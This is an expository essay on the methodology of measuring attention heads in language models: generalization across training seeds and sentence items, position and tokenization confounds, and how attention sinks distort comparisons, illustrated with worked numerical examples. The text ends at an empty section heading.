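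Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4, a 2023 model, to count how often "mango" appeared in lists of 15 words. It was right in 61.2% of 500 trials, with a conventional margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Accuracy rose to 88.6% when they slightly reworded the prompt and put the list before the question instead of after it. With lists of 20 words, replacing "mango" and "peach" with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered accuracy from 48.2% to 29.6%. These results concern one older model's answers, not its attention heads, but they show that hundreds of trials with one wording can give a precise but misleading estimate.

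The psychologist Tal Yarkoni has made a similar argument about his own field. *"The Generalizability Crisis" in the Human Sciences*, a blog post endorsing his paper, quotes his view that many of psychology's problems, including the replication crisis, stem from neglecting generalizability in statistical analysis.

### What takes the place of participants?

A by-participants analysis supports a claim about people in general because it samples many people. A study of one head in one model has no equivalent sample. Generating text at random from the model doesn't provide one, because randomness in choosing the next token doesn't change the attention weights within a given sentence.

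One option is to sample different models, as Benito-Santos and colleagues did when they compared how well models detect sexism in English and Spanish tweets. They treated each pretrained model as a participant, nested within one of three architectures. Their analysis of single-language models had 36 data points but only six models, three for each language. They warn against replacing such an analysis with a separate t-test for each of the six combinations of task and scoring mode, because the chance of at least one false positive would be about 27%. That chance is much higher in a study that tests all 144 heads of GPT-2 separately. The three architectures are also a very small, non-random sample.

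Models trained from different random seeds are closer to human participants, since they share an architecture and training data but develop separately. Benito-Santos and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Reimers and Gurevych in which changing the seed alone produced statistically significant differences in performance. A finding about an attention head in one model may therefore not hold in a model trained from another seed.

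Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, examined this for 1-back heads. He used nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and measured every head at 16 points in training on sentences from ten English stories. A head's score for a sentence of $n$ tokens was its average attention weight to the preceding token:

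$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} \alpha_{i,\,i-1}$$

For each seed, Trott tracked the highest score of any head. In all four model sizes, this score began to rise sharply at around 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, less than 1% of the way through training. A single curve fitted to all the seeds and sizes explained 95% of the variance. Training curves had an average correlation of .99 between seeds of the same model size and .95 between different sizes. The shared timing of the rise is better evidence of regularity than these correlations, because any two curves that stay low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly.

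The heads' location was less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest 1-back heads tended to appear in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and there was little agreement between model sizes. Trott concluded that the timing of 1-back heads is systematic but their location is not.

Trott also used mixed models with seed as a random intercept to compare model sizes. In larger models, 1-back attention developed earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. The difference in peak may be partly an artifact, since larger models have more heads and the highest of many scores tends to exceed the highest of a few. The random intercept probably accounts for little, because each training run provides only one value per measure. The intercept can therefore only group runs of different sizes that share a seed number, and it is unclear how much these runs have in common. As Trott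 notes, the study measured only where heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions.

### Why head numbers do not line up

A researcher with nine seeds might want to average the score of, say, the second head in layer 3 over all of them. That average has no clear meaning, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. The layer adds the outputs of its $H$ heads together:

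$$\text{attention output at token } i = \sum_{h=1}^{H} y_i^{(h)}$$

Because an attention layer sums its heads' outputs, two heads in the same layer could swap all their matrices without changing the model's behavior. Nothing in training therefore ties a function to a particular head number.

Suppose a layer has four heads, and in every seed one of them is a 1-back head with a score of 0.9 while the other three score 0.1. If the 1-back head is equally likely to have any of the four head numbers, the expected average score for each number across seeds is (0.9 + 3 × 0.1)/4 = 0.3. None of the averages would be close to 0.9, although every seed contains a 1-back head.

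In a mixed model, sentences are crossed with seeds because the models trained from different seeds can all process the same sentences. Heads are nested in seeds because the second head in one model has no special relation to the second head in another. Treating head number as a crossed random effect would wrongly assume that heads with the same number correspond across seeds.

The researcher instead has to identify the matching head in each seed by what it does. One way is to take the head with the highest score, as Trott did, but the highest of several scores is partly high by chance. If a researcher selects a head for its response to plausibility and then tests the same response on the same sentences, the effect will look too large. Choosing the head with one set of items and testing it with another avoids this. The second set should contain new words as well as new sentences, or the head's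 responses to particular words will carry over.

### How many items and how many seeds?

Once each seed has a matching head, the mixed model can include random intercepts and slopes for both seeds and items. With $S$ seeds and $I$ items, the variance of the estimated average effect is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{I} + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{SI}$$

where the first two variances describe how much the effect differs between seeds and between items. Because all the seeds process the same items, the model can now separate the items' slopes from the residual, which was impossible with one seed.

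More seeds reduce the first and last terms but leave the middle one unchanged. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014) pointed out this limit in experiments with human participants, where a small set of items limits power no matter how many people take part. Suppose the average effect is 0.3 and varies between items with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 10 items, a study has at most about a 40% chance of finding a significant effect, even with unlimited seeds. The maximum rises to 72% with 20 items and 96% with 40. Running more sentences through a model also takes far less compute than training another seed.

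An experiment on one seed supports a claim only about that trained model, even with thousands of items, just as testing 500 names in one template supports a claim only about names. Trott points out that developers have not released multiple seeds for most models. Pythia is one of the exceptions, so for now the best evidence on how heads vary between seeds comes from small models.

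## How do position and tokenization differ between matched sentences?

Two sentences can match on word frequency and length in letters but still differ in how many tokens they contain or how far the cue is from the target. Either difference can change a head's attention weights by itself. If all the items share such a confound, adding more items and seeds makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the confound.

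### Heads that follow a fixed offset

Some heads attend to the token a fixed number of positions away. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal et al., 2019) found four heads in BERT-base that gave, on average, more than half of their attention to the previous token, and five that gave more than half to the next token.

They also tested how well each head links grammatically related words in newspaper sentences. For each word, they took the other word with the highest attention weight as the head's prediction. Related words are often neighbours, so they compared the heads with a baseline that always predicts the word at a fixed offset, using the best offset for each relation.

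| Relation | Best head | Best fixed offset |
|---|---|---|
| Particle to its verb | 99.1% | 91.4% (previous word) |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | 70.4% | 70.2% (next word) |
| Adjective to its noun | 75.6% | 68.3% (next word) |
| Determiner to its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% (next word) |
| Direct object to its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% (two words back) |

For particles, guessing the previous word is almost as accurate as using the best head, so that head would look the most impressive only if the baseline were left out. Position explains much less of the result for direct objects. For adjectives modifying nouns, as in "marinated lamb", the best head beats the baseline by only 7.3 points. Each figure is for the best of 144 heads, so the lead of 0.2 points for noun modifiers is no evidence that the head responds to anything except position.

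The baseline is informative in newspaper text because word order varies. But in sentences like "She liked the marinated lamb", guessing the previous word is always right, so Rivière and Trott also tested sentences that separate the cue from the target, such as "She liked the marinated kind of lamb".

### How position enters the raw score

GPT-2 uses absolute position encodings. The model learns one vector for each position and adds it to the vector of the token that stands there. Let $t$ be a token's vector and $p$ the vector of its position. If we ignore bias terms and the rescaling that comes before the first layer, the raw score in that layer has four parts:

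$$s_{ij} = (t_i + p_i)^\top M\,(t_j + p_j) = t_i^\top M t_j + t_i^\top M p_j + p_i^\top M t_j + p_i^\top M p_j$$

The matrix $M$ combines the head's query and key matrices with the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. The term with two $t$s depends only on the words, and the term with two $p$s depends only on their positions. If the purely positional term dominates, the head's attention depends mostly on position, whatever the words are. Because of the mixed terms, a word's score can change when the word moves. An extra word at the start of one sentence shifts all the later words, so it can change their raw scores even though the distances between them stay the same.

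The Pythia, Llama and Gemma models use rotary position encodings. As Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, explain, this method divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Rotating a query and a key by the same extra angle leaves their dot product unchanged, so position affects the score only through the distance between the tokens:

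$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_m \big(q_i^{(m)}\big)^\top R\big((j-i)\,g_m\big)\,k_j^{(m)}$$

Here $q^{(m)}$ and $k^{(m)}$ are the $m$-th pairs before rotation, $R$ is a rotation, and $g_m$ is the angle that pair turns per token. In the standard version, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian (57 degrees) per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian.

Suppose the fastest pair contributes 4 to the raw score when the cue is directly before the target, because the query and key point the same way. Inserting two tokens between the cue and target turns the query and key 2 radians apart, so the contribution falls to 4 × cos 2, or about −1.7. If the slowest pair had contributed 4, it would still contribute about 4 after the insertion. Inserting two tokens can therefore greatly change how a head behaves if it relies on fast pairs, but barely affect a head that relies on slow pairs.

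In Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found that query and key vectors were on average much longer in the slow pairs. Two first-layer heads stood out for using the fast pairs, and both had positional attention patterns. Results for Llama 3.1 8B were consistent with these findings.

Barbero and colleagues proved that in models with rotary encodings, for any query and any distance, some key gives the largest attention weight at exactly that distance. They also proved that for random queries and keys, the expected raw score is zero at every distance. So although many researchers have assumed that rotary encodings make attention fade with distance, those who correct for distance can't assume a smooth decline. Absolute position may also matter in these models, because the causal mask leaves each token with a different number of tokens to attend to.

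### Longer contexts divide attention among more tokens

Suppose every word in "She liked the marinated lamb" is one token, and a head attends evenly from "lamb" to all five tokens, including "lamb" itself. The cue, "marinated", then receives a weight of 0.20. In "She liked the marinated kind of lamb", which has seven tokens, the same head gives the cue a weight of about 0.14. That is 29% less, even though the head attends evenly in both sentences.

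*LaPA²* (2025), a paper on controlling long generated texts, calls this attention dilution. If the raw scores have the same distribution at every position, the expected share of a fixed stretch of text is its length divided by the total length. More generally, if the inserted tokens take a share $f$ of the attention and the other raw scores stay the same, the cue's new weight is

$$\alpha' = \alpha\,(1 - f)$$

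In the example, $f$ is 2/7 and 0.20 × 5/7 gives 0.14.

The effect of a few extra tokens depends on how sharply the head focuses. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, showed that no attention weight among $n$ tokens can exceed $e^{\delta}/n$, where the spread $\delta$ is the difference between the highest and lowest raw scores. If the spread is bounded, every weight must therefore shrink toward zero as the text grows. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the spread averaged 5.69 across the heads of Gemma 2B. At that spread and length, no token can receive more than 7.4% of the attention.

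In a short sentence, the same spread allows almost complete focus on one token. If the cue has the highest raw score and all the other tokens share the lowest, a spread of 5.69 gives the cue 0.987 of the attention among five tokens and 0.980 among seven. Adding two tokens therefore reduces the cue's weight by more than a quarter in the evenly attending head but by less than 1% in the focused head. Comparing these reductions can make the focused head look more robust even if the way each head scores tokens hasn't changed.

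The log ratio of the cue's weight to a reference word's weight removes dilution, unless the model's softmax depends on input length. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes retrieval failures in very large document collections to dilution, and studies a remedy that multiplies all raw scores by a constant times $\log N$, where $N$ is the input size. If $N$ is counted in tokens, lengthening the input from five tokens to seven would make every log ratio 21% larger.

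### Circuits that record position

Position causes a different problem in automated circuit searches, many of which estimate a connection's effect on the output at each position and then add up the estimates. A connection that raises the model's preference for the correct answer by 2 at one word and lowers it by 2 at another gets a total of zero. A connection with small effects at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

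In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay and colleagues measured both problems in GPT-2 small on the task of finding the indirect object. They ranked the connections with one method that let effects cancel across positions and another that didn't. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when they applied a single method to different subsets of the data. For the second problem, the corresponding differences were 17.5% and 3.6%.

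Their alternative scores each connection separately at each position. It also includes connections between positions, which run through a head's queries, keys and values. To combine sentences of different lengths, it uses a schema that assigns every token to a role. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", "war" fills the role of subject, and in another sentence both words of "Black Plague" fill it. The method adds up the effects of all tokens in a role.

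Haklay and colleagues tested this on three tasks with GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B. They measured how often a circuit's top prediction matched the full model's. Position-aware circuits reached high agreement with far fewer connections than position-blind ones. Faithfulness also depended on how the schema divided the text. When the model had to complete a year, small circuits were less faithful if the schema grouped all four digits of the earlier year than if it separated the first two digits from the last two.

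Knowing where a connection matters does not show why it matters there, so the experimenter still has to vary the position of the cue.

### When a tokenizer splits a word

Tokenizers usually build their vocabularies from character sequences that are frequent in a corpus, so common words tend to be single tokens and rarer words several. The splits don't have to follow the meaningful parts of a word. For example, *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-2 splits "Predictive" after the "P".

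Two words of equal length can have different numbers of tokens. "Marinated" and "wandering" both have nine letters. Suppose a tokenizer keeps "wandering" whole but splits "marinated" into "marin" and "ated". "She liked the wandering lamb" then has five tokens and "She liked the marinated lamb" has six. The extra token moves "lamb" from the fifth position to the sixth, which can change its raw attention scores in a model with absolute encodings. It also puts "She", "liked" and "the" one token further from "lamb", which can change their scores in a model with rotary encodings. In both kinds of model, attention is divided among one more token.

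Haklay and colleagues found an extreme case in a task where the model must give a later year after a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17". GPT-2 small succeeded on every prompt, while the much larger Llama-3-8B succeeded on none. Llama's tokenizer splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, so its training data presumably never had one two-digit token following another, and the model generated blank space instead. Comparing the two models on these prompts would therefore measure the difference between their tokenizers.

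### Summing or averaging

When a word has several tokens, the researcher has to combine their attention weights, and the rule for combining them can change which word appears to receive more attention. Suppose a head at "lamb" gives "marin" 0.30 and "ated" 0.20, and in the other sentence gives "wandering" 0.40. "Marinated" scores higher than "wandering" if the researcher adds the weights of its pieces, for a total of 0.50, but lower if the researcher averages them, which gives 0.25.

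About 8% of the words in Clark and colleagues' sentences were split. They added up the weights over the tokens of the word that receives attention and averaged over the tokens of the word from which they measured it. If the target $T$ has $|T|$ tokens and $C$ is the cue, the rule is

$$A(T \to C) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T}\sum_{j \in C}\alpha_{ij}$$

The result is still a share of attention. Each token's weights sum to 1, so the sum of $A$ over all the words in the sentence is $|T|/|T| = 1$. Averaging over the cue's tokens would change this total. In the example, the tokens other than "marin" and "ated" hold 0.50 of the attention, so adding the averaged 0.25 gives 0.75. Summing over the target's tokens would also change the total, to 2 for a two-token target.

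Rivière and Trott averaged attention over the tokens of both the cue and the target, so a head that gave all of its attention to a two-token cue would score only 0.50. This matters less when they compare heads on the same sentences than it would if they compared cues with different numbers of tokens.

The comparison can be unfair even when the result is a share of attention. A head that attends evenly gives "wandering" 0.20 in the five-token sentence. In the six-token sentence, it gives "marinated" 0.33 if the researcher adds the weights of the pieces and 0.17 if they average them. Adding therefore favours the split word, while averaging favours the whole one. The researcher can correct for this by subtracting the share that even attention would produce, which is the number of cue tokens divided by the number of visible tokens. With added weights, this leaves 0 in both sentences for this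 head. The correction is exact only for even attention, so checking whether a result holds under both rules is still useful.

Splitting the target causes another problem in models with a causal mask. If a tokenizer splits "zither" into "z" and "ither", the attention weights from "z" can't depend on the rest of the word, because the mask hides it. Averaging over the target's tokens mixes these weights with those from "ither", which can depend on the whole word. A researcher can instead measure attention from only the target's last token. The result is still a share of attention, because it comes from a single token.

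### Tokens or words?

Psycholinguists who use language models to predict reading times face the same choice of unit. *Probing for Reading Times* (2026) adds the surprisals of a word's tokens but averages their internal vectors. Because surprisals are logarithms of probabilities, adding them gives the surprisal of the whole character sequence. Kiegeland and colleagues point out that the sum leaves out the probability that the word ends there, since the same characters could begin a longer word.

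Using only a word's first token is simpler but can change the results. Psycholinguists use entropy to measure how uncertain a reader is about the next word. *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?* (Clark, Oh and Schuler, 2025) reports that calculating entropy from the first token alone underestimates it, and that first-token and whole-word entropy gave different results when used to predict reading times. Measuring attention to only the first token of a cue is a similar shortcut.

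Kiegeland and colleagues propose that researchers choose their units first and then convert the model's token probabilities into probabilities for those units. They tested this with GPT-2 small and the eye movements of 46 people reading 12 short texts. Surprisal improved predictions of the total time readers spent looking at a word, whichever definition of a word the researchers used. For the first fixation, though, one definition gave a significant result when the space between two words counted as part of the earlier word but not when it counted as part of the later one.

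They also found that changing the unit changes the control variables, because a token has its own length and frequency. *Surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) makes a more basic objection to the reading-time studies, arguing that correcting for word boundaries changes the assumptions about what readers predict.

The conversion works on probabilities, so it can't turn a head's attention to tokens into attention to words. Kiegeland and colleagues consider tokens a natural unit when the aim is to describe the model itself, which suits a claim such as "this head attends to the preceding token". A claim that a head attends to the disambiguating word depends on a rule for combining tokens.

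### Which remedy fits which comparison?

The simplest remedy is to keep only items whose key words are single tokens, as Ryu did. This avoids the choice between adding and averaging, but it biases the items toward frequent words and can remove many of them. If nine in ten candidate words are single tokens, and an item needs five of them, only 59% of items will remain, or about 19 out of 32. Which items remain also depends on the tokenizer, so a study that compares two models has to use words that are single tokens in both.

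Matching the number of tokens keeps more of the rarer words in the study. For example, "marinated" can stay if the cue in the other condition also has two tokens. The total length, the position of the target and the distances between words are then equal across conditions, and the rule for combining tokens affects the size of a difference but not its direction. The kinds of tokens may still differ. If one cue splits into two recognizable words and the other into fragments, a head might attend mostly to one token of the first cue but spread its attention over both tokens of the second.

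If the cue and target are the same number of tokens apart in every sentence, distance cannot explain a difference between conditions. However, an experiment has to vary the distance to show that a head responds to the cue and not to its position. Distance does not become a confound if each distance occurs equally often in each condition.

Researchers who can't control the distance between cue and target can add it to the regression as a covariate, but a linear term can fit poorly. Suppose a previous-token head gives the cue an attention weight of 0.90 at distance 1 and 0.02 at distances 3 and 5. A straight line fitted to these three points predicts 0.31 at distance 3, whereas a separate coefficient for each distance would fit all three exactly. No covariate can separate the effect of distance from that of condition if the distance is always 1 in one condition and always 3 in the other. Differences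 in total length need their own covariate, because a sentence can be longer without the cue being farther from the target.

Inserting filler words is the easiest way to vary the distance to the cue, but the model can also attend to the filler. In the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, Rivière and Trott found several heads that attended strongly to the last word of the inserted phrase, although they had given the cue little weight when it was in the same position. That last word was usually a common one such as "of", and Rivière and Trott suggest that these heads may respond to properties such as word frequency. If the cue receives less weight after an insertion, the cause may be its new position or competition from the filler.

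A control sentence of the same length helps separate these explanations. "She also really liked the marinated lamb" has as many words as "She liked the marinated kind of lamb", but its extra words come before the cue. If every word is one token, a head that attends evenly gives the cue a weight of 0.14 in both sentences. A previous-token head gives the cue most of its attention in the control sentence and little in the "kind of" sentence. If a head's weight on the cue falls only in the "kind of" sentence, the weights on "kind" and "of" show whether the lost weight moved to the fillers. If it moved to "of", the head could be responding to either the position or the word, so the test also needs fillers that end in other words, such as "marinated roast lamb".

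## How do attention sinks distort comparisons between conditions?

Many heads in a trained model give most of their attention to the first token, whatever that token is. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of the attention goes to the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that many models place before the text. When one token takes this much, a small change in its share causes a large relative change in the weight of every other word, including the cue.

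### Measuring a sink

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives a lot of attention but carries little information. In models that generate text, sinks are mostly first tokens, but also include delimiters such as full stops and line breaks.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, introduced a widely used measure. For each head, they average the weight that the $T$ tokens of a text give to the first one:

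$$\bar\alpha_1 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\alpha_{i1}$$

A head has a sink if this average exceeds 0.3. By that criterion, 77% of the heads in GPT2-XL and 99% of those in LLaMA3-8B have one. Sinks appear even in the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, which Rivière and Trott used to study "lamb".

The measure works poorly for short test sentences because early tokens have few others to attend to. In a five-token sentence, a head that attends evenly gives the first token an average weight of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)/5 = 0.46, so it would count as having a sink. Over 64 tokens, the same head's average is 0.07. When the question concerns one target, the weight from that target to the first token is more informative.

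### Why sinks arise

One explanation for attention sinks is that softmax makes a token's attention weights sum to 1, so a head has to put its attention somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant. Fu, Song and colleagues (2026) call this "attention underload" in *Attention Needs to Focus*. Gu and colleagues tested the idea by training models with a sigmoid function, which turns each raw score into a weight separately. In models with a billion parameters, 45% of heads had a sink with softmax and 2% with the sigmoid. In smaller models, sinks returned when they rescaled the sigmoid weights to sum to 1.

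Gu and colleagues also argue that the first token works as an implicit bias term. Its key vector points in nearly the same direction as most query vectors, so it gets a high raw score from almost any token, but its value vector is short and adds little to the output. When they gave each head an extra learned key whose value vector was zero, 73% of heads had a sink at the extra key and none at the first token.

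Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks might be useful because they slow the mixing of information between tokens, which can make the tokens' vectors too similar after many layers. A head that attends to a token with a short value vector leaves the target token's vector almost unchanged. When the researchers changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", other tokens' vectors changed much more without the beginning-of-sequence token. Removing that token also gives the model unfamiliar input, which may account for part of the difference. In models of about 120 million parameters, sinks were almost absent after training on contexts of 128 tokens and much more common after training on longer ones.

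These explanations are compatible. The softmax creates surplus attention, the first token's key attracts it, and the slower mixing may explain why training preserves this pattern.

### Is it the word or the position?

In GPT-2, position matters far more. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in the 124-million-parameter version to three components that work together:

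- Each head adds a learned constant, the query bias, to all its queries. Part of every raw score is therefore the product of this bias and the other token's key, which is the same for all targets.
- The first layer's MLP block turns the encoding of position 1 into a vector with a few very large components.
- The head's key matrix maps those components onto the direction of the query bias, so position 1 gets a high raw score from every token.

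They disrupted each component in turn and measured the average attention to position 1 in layers 4 to 11, using 300 texts of 40 tokens.

| Intervention | Attention to position 1 |
|---|---|
| None | .563 |
| Set the query biases to zero | .251 |
| Replace the encoding of position 1 with that of position 2 | .017 |
| Zero the parts of the key matrices that read the three largest components | .367 |
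| Zero three random parts of the key matrices | .563 |
| Zero the first token's embedding | .561 |

Erasing the identity of the first word left the sink almost intact. The circuit is specific to models like GPT-2, since sinks also form in models without query biases, MLP blocks or position encodings, as Ran-Milo and colleagues point out.

In other models, the token itself can matter as well as its position. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, swapped the beginning-of-sequence token with the token at position 16. In Llama-2-7B, 93.2% of heads originally had a sink at position 1 and almost none at position 16. After the swap, 91.8% had a sink at position 1, which now held an ordinary token, and 76.0% had one at position 16. In Mistral-7B, the sink mostly followed the token, and after the swap 16.8% of heads had a sink at position 1 and 63.8% had one at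 position 16.

Kiya and colleagues attribute the effect of position largely to the causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention layer passes on its value vector without mixing in any others. In texts without a beginning-of-sequence token, they forced the token at position 16 to attend only to itself. The share of heads with a sink at that position rose from under 1% to 84% in Llama-2-7B and 47% in Pythia-1B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral-7B. Changing the rotary encoding of the first token's key had little effect in most of the models.

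### How a sink can double the cue's weight

Let $r$ be the cue's share of the attention that does not go to the sink. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, use the identity

$$\alpha_{\text{cue}} = (1 - \alpha_{\text{sink}})\, r$$

Suppose a head at "lamb" has a sink at "She" in both sentences below and gives the cue 40% of its remaining attention.

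| | "She liked the friendly lamb" | "She liked the marinated lamb" |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on "She" | .90 | .80 |
| Cue's share of the rest | .40 | .40 |
| Weight on the cue | .04 | .08 |

The cue's weight doubles only because the sink's weight falls. The weights on "liked", "the" and "lamb" double too, so relative to the other words, "marinated" gets no more weight than "friendly" does. If the same thing happened in every item of an experiment like Ryu's, the head's accuracy would be 100%.

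The doubling does affect the head's output. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, every word, including the cue, contributes twice as much in the second sentence. Fu, Zeng and colleagues therefore interpret $1 - \alpha_{\text{sink}}$ as a gate that scales the whole head. In the example, the head is more active at "lamb" after "marinated", but its preference for the cue over other words is no stronger.

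The distortion is greatest in heads with large sinks. A drop in the sink's weight from .90 to .88 raises every other weight by 20%, whereas a drop from .20 to .18 raises them by only 2.5%.

### Why matching misses the problem

Frequency norms, word lengths and plausibility ratings describe words, but a sink depends mainly on a token's position and how the model represents that position. "Marinated" and "friendly" could match on every property in a psycholinguistic database, and the sink could still receive a different share of attention in each condition. The log odds of attending to something other than the sink depend on all the raw scores from the target, and in the example they rise from −2.20 to −1.39. A drop of 0.81 in the raw score of "She", relative to the other words, is enough to double the cue's weight. In a later layer, anything that changes the query at "lamb" could cause this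 drop, including words unrelated to the meaning of "lamb".

Running short sentences in isolation makes the problem worse. The tokenizers of some models, including Pythia, do not add a beginning-of-sequence token, so "She" is the first token unless the researcher puts something before it. In the middle of a novel, "She" would rarely be a sink, and it has no special status for a human reader. Punctuation can create another imbalance, because a comma that appears before the target in only one condition may become a second sink.

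### When the cue comes first

In "Marinated lamb tastes best", the cue is both the first token and the token just before the target. If a head at "lamb" gives "Marinated" a weight of 0.85, it could be responding to the word's meaning, attending to the previous token, or using the first token as a sink. Replacing "Marinated" with "Friendly" may leave the weight high in all three cases.

Adding a word before the cue helps separate these explanations. If the head assigns .80 to "The" and .05 to "marinated" in "The marinated lamb tastes best", then the earlier weight on "marinated" was mostly due to its being in first position. If "marinated" still gets .85, a sink at position 1 cannot explain the result, though a previous-token head still could.

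The same overlap affects Trott's 1-back score, because for the second token, the previous token is also the first token. This is one of only two pairs in a three-word phrase, compared with one of hundreds in a long story.

### Correcting for the sink

The simplest precaution is to begin every sentence with the same token, preferably the beginning-of-sequence token if the model was trained with one. This moves the sink off the test words and lets the researcher study a cue that would otherwise come first. However, the prefix does not remove the distortion, because it can still receive .90 of the attention in one condition and .80 in the other.

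Whether to add the token also depends on the model's training. Barbero and colleagues tested this with their 120-million-parameter models. When the token always came first in training, omitting it reduced the share of heads with a sink from 91% to almost zero. It also raised the average loss from 2.69 to 7.56, which makes the correct next token about 130 times less probable. In a model trained without a fixed first token, about 65% of heads had a sink with or without the token. A study that omits a token the model relies on may therefore remove the sink but measure a malfunctioning model.

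Other corrections change the measure. The table applies several of them to the example, assuming that "liked" receives 20% of the attention outside the sink.

| Measure | "friendly" | "marinated" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue's attention weight | .04 | .08 | .04 |
| Log odds of the cue's weight | −3.18 | −2.44 | 0.74 |
| Log ratio of the cue to "She" | −3.11 | −2.30 | 0.81 |
| Cue's share without the sink | .40 | .40 | 0 |
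| Log ratio of the cue to "liked" | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

Renormalizing means dividing the cue's weight by the total weight on all tokens except the sink (here .10 and .20). It requires the researcher to identify every sink. If a comma also acts as a sink and stays in the total, part of the distortion remains.

The log ratio of attention on one word to attention on a reference word cancels the effect of any sink, provided that neither word is a sink. "She" gives the largest spurious difference in log units, although it would seem a natural reference because it occurs in both sentences. In Ryu's sentences, "butler" would be a safer reference than "Sue", which comes first and so may be a sink.

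Researchers can also weight attention by the length of the value vectors, as Kobayashi and colleagues did. Fu, Zeng and colleagues found that the first token's value vector was close to zero in several standard models, and that setting it to exactly zero barely affected performance. Weighting by length stops the sink from looking like the most important token in a sentence, but it does not make the two sentences comparable. If all the other value vectors have length 1, the cue's contribution still doubles from .04 to .08. Dividing by the total contribution of all tokens reduces this increase, but if the sink's vector has length 0.05, the cue's share still rises from .28 to .33.

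Some sinks may carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, cites an analysis in which the sink carried global information that influenced the output. Researchers should therefore measure the sink's value vector in the model and head they are studying before discarding the sink.

### Nearly inactive heads

Renormalizing can make a trivial difference look important. Suppose the sink takes .998 of the attention in both conditions, and the cue's weight is .0010 in one and .0004 in the other. Without the sink, the cue's share falls from .50 to .20, although less than a thousandth of the head's attention has moved. The log ratio can exaggerate small differences in the same way. Training probably does little to refine a head's ranking of words it barely uses, so these differences may be arbitrary.

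Many heads may be in this state. Fu, Zeng and colleagues cite two studies in which zeroing more than a quarter of a model's heads preserved its accuracy. They measure a head's importance as its average value of $1 - \alpha_{\text{sink}}$ over all tokens. A head with a large sink may still matter for some tasks, so an ablation is a useful check. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) does this in three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, plotting the effect of removing single heads on a general-knowledge test against the heads' sink scores.

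Averages over whole texts can also hide a head that is active only occasionally. Barbero and colleagues describe a first-layer head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning-of-sequence token, which acts as the sink. Its value vector is longest for the apostrophe and shortest for the sink. This head would look inactive in most text, although it responds strongly to apostrophes. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports that many heads in an arithmetic circuit attended to the beginning-of-sequence token, but mostly at positions that were not causally relevant to the task.

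A researcher should therefore judge whether a head is active at the target, in sentences where the head is supposed to respond. One option is to set a threshold in advance, such as requiring at least .05 of the attention to go to tokens other than the sink in at least one condition. Heads or items that fail should be excluded whole, which keeps the conditions balanced. Excluding individual sentences may remove more from one condition than the other and undo the counterbalancing.

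### When the sink is the effect

When a head like the one that detects apostrophes finds its trigger, the main sign is a change in the sink's weight. A plausibility head might likewise attend mostly to the first token until it encounters a verb and noun that fit together. Automatically removing the sink could then remove the effect the researcher is looking for.

Two heads can show the same change in the sink for different reasons. In the earlier example, the sink fell from .90 to .80 and the weights on all the other words doubled. Suppose instead that only the cue's raw score rises, by log 4, or 1.39:

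| Weight at "lamb" | "friendly" | "marinated", sink changes | "marinated", cue changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She" | .90 | .80 | .80 |
| Cue | .04 | .08 | .14 |
| "liked" | .02 | .04 | .02 |
| Cue's share without the sink | .40 | .40 | .73 |

When the cue's score rises, the cue takes attention from the sink, and the effect remains after renormalization. The log ratio of the cue's attention to that of "liked" rises by 1.39, exactly the change in the raw score. When only the sink's score changes, renormalization and the log ratio both show zero effect, but the head may still have responded to the condition by becoming more active.

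The solution is to analyse the head's preference for the cue separately from its overall activity. The log ratio of attention weights between non-sink words shows whether the preference changed, and the log odds of $1 - \alpha_{\text{sink}}$ show whether the activity changed. Both measures can be used in a crossed design with an analysis by items. Activity needs its own controls because a longer sentence divides attention among more words, which can lower the sink's share regardless of the condition.

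### Models with little or no sink

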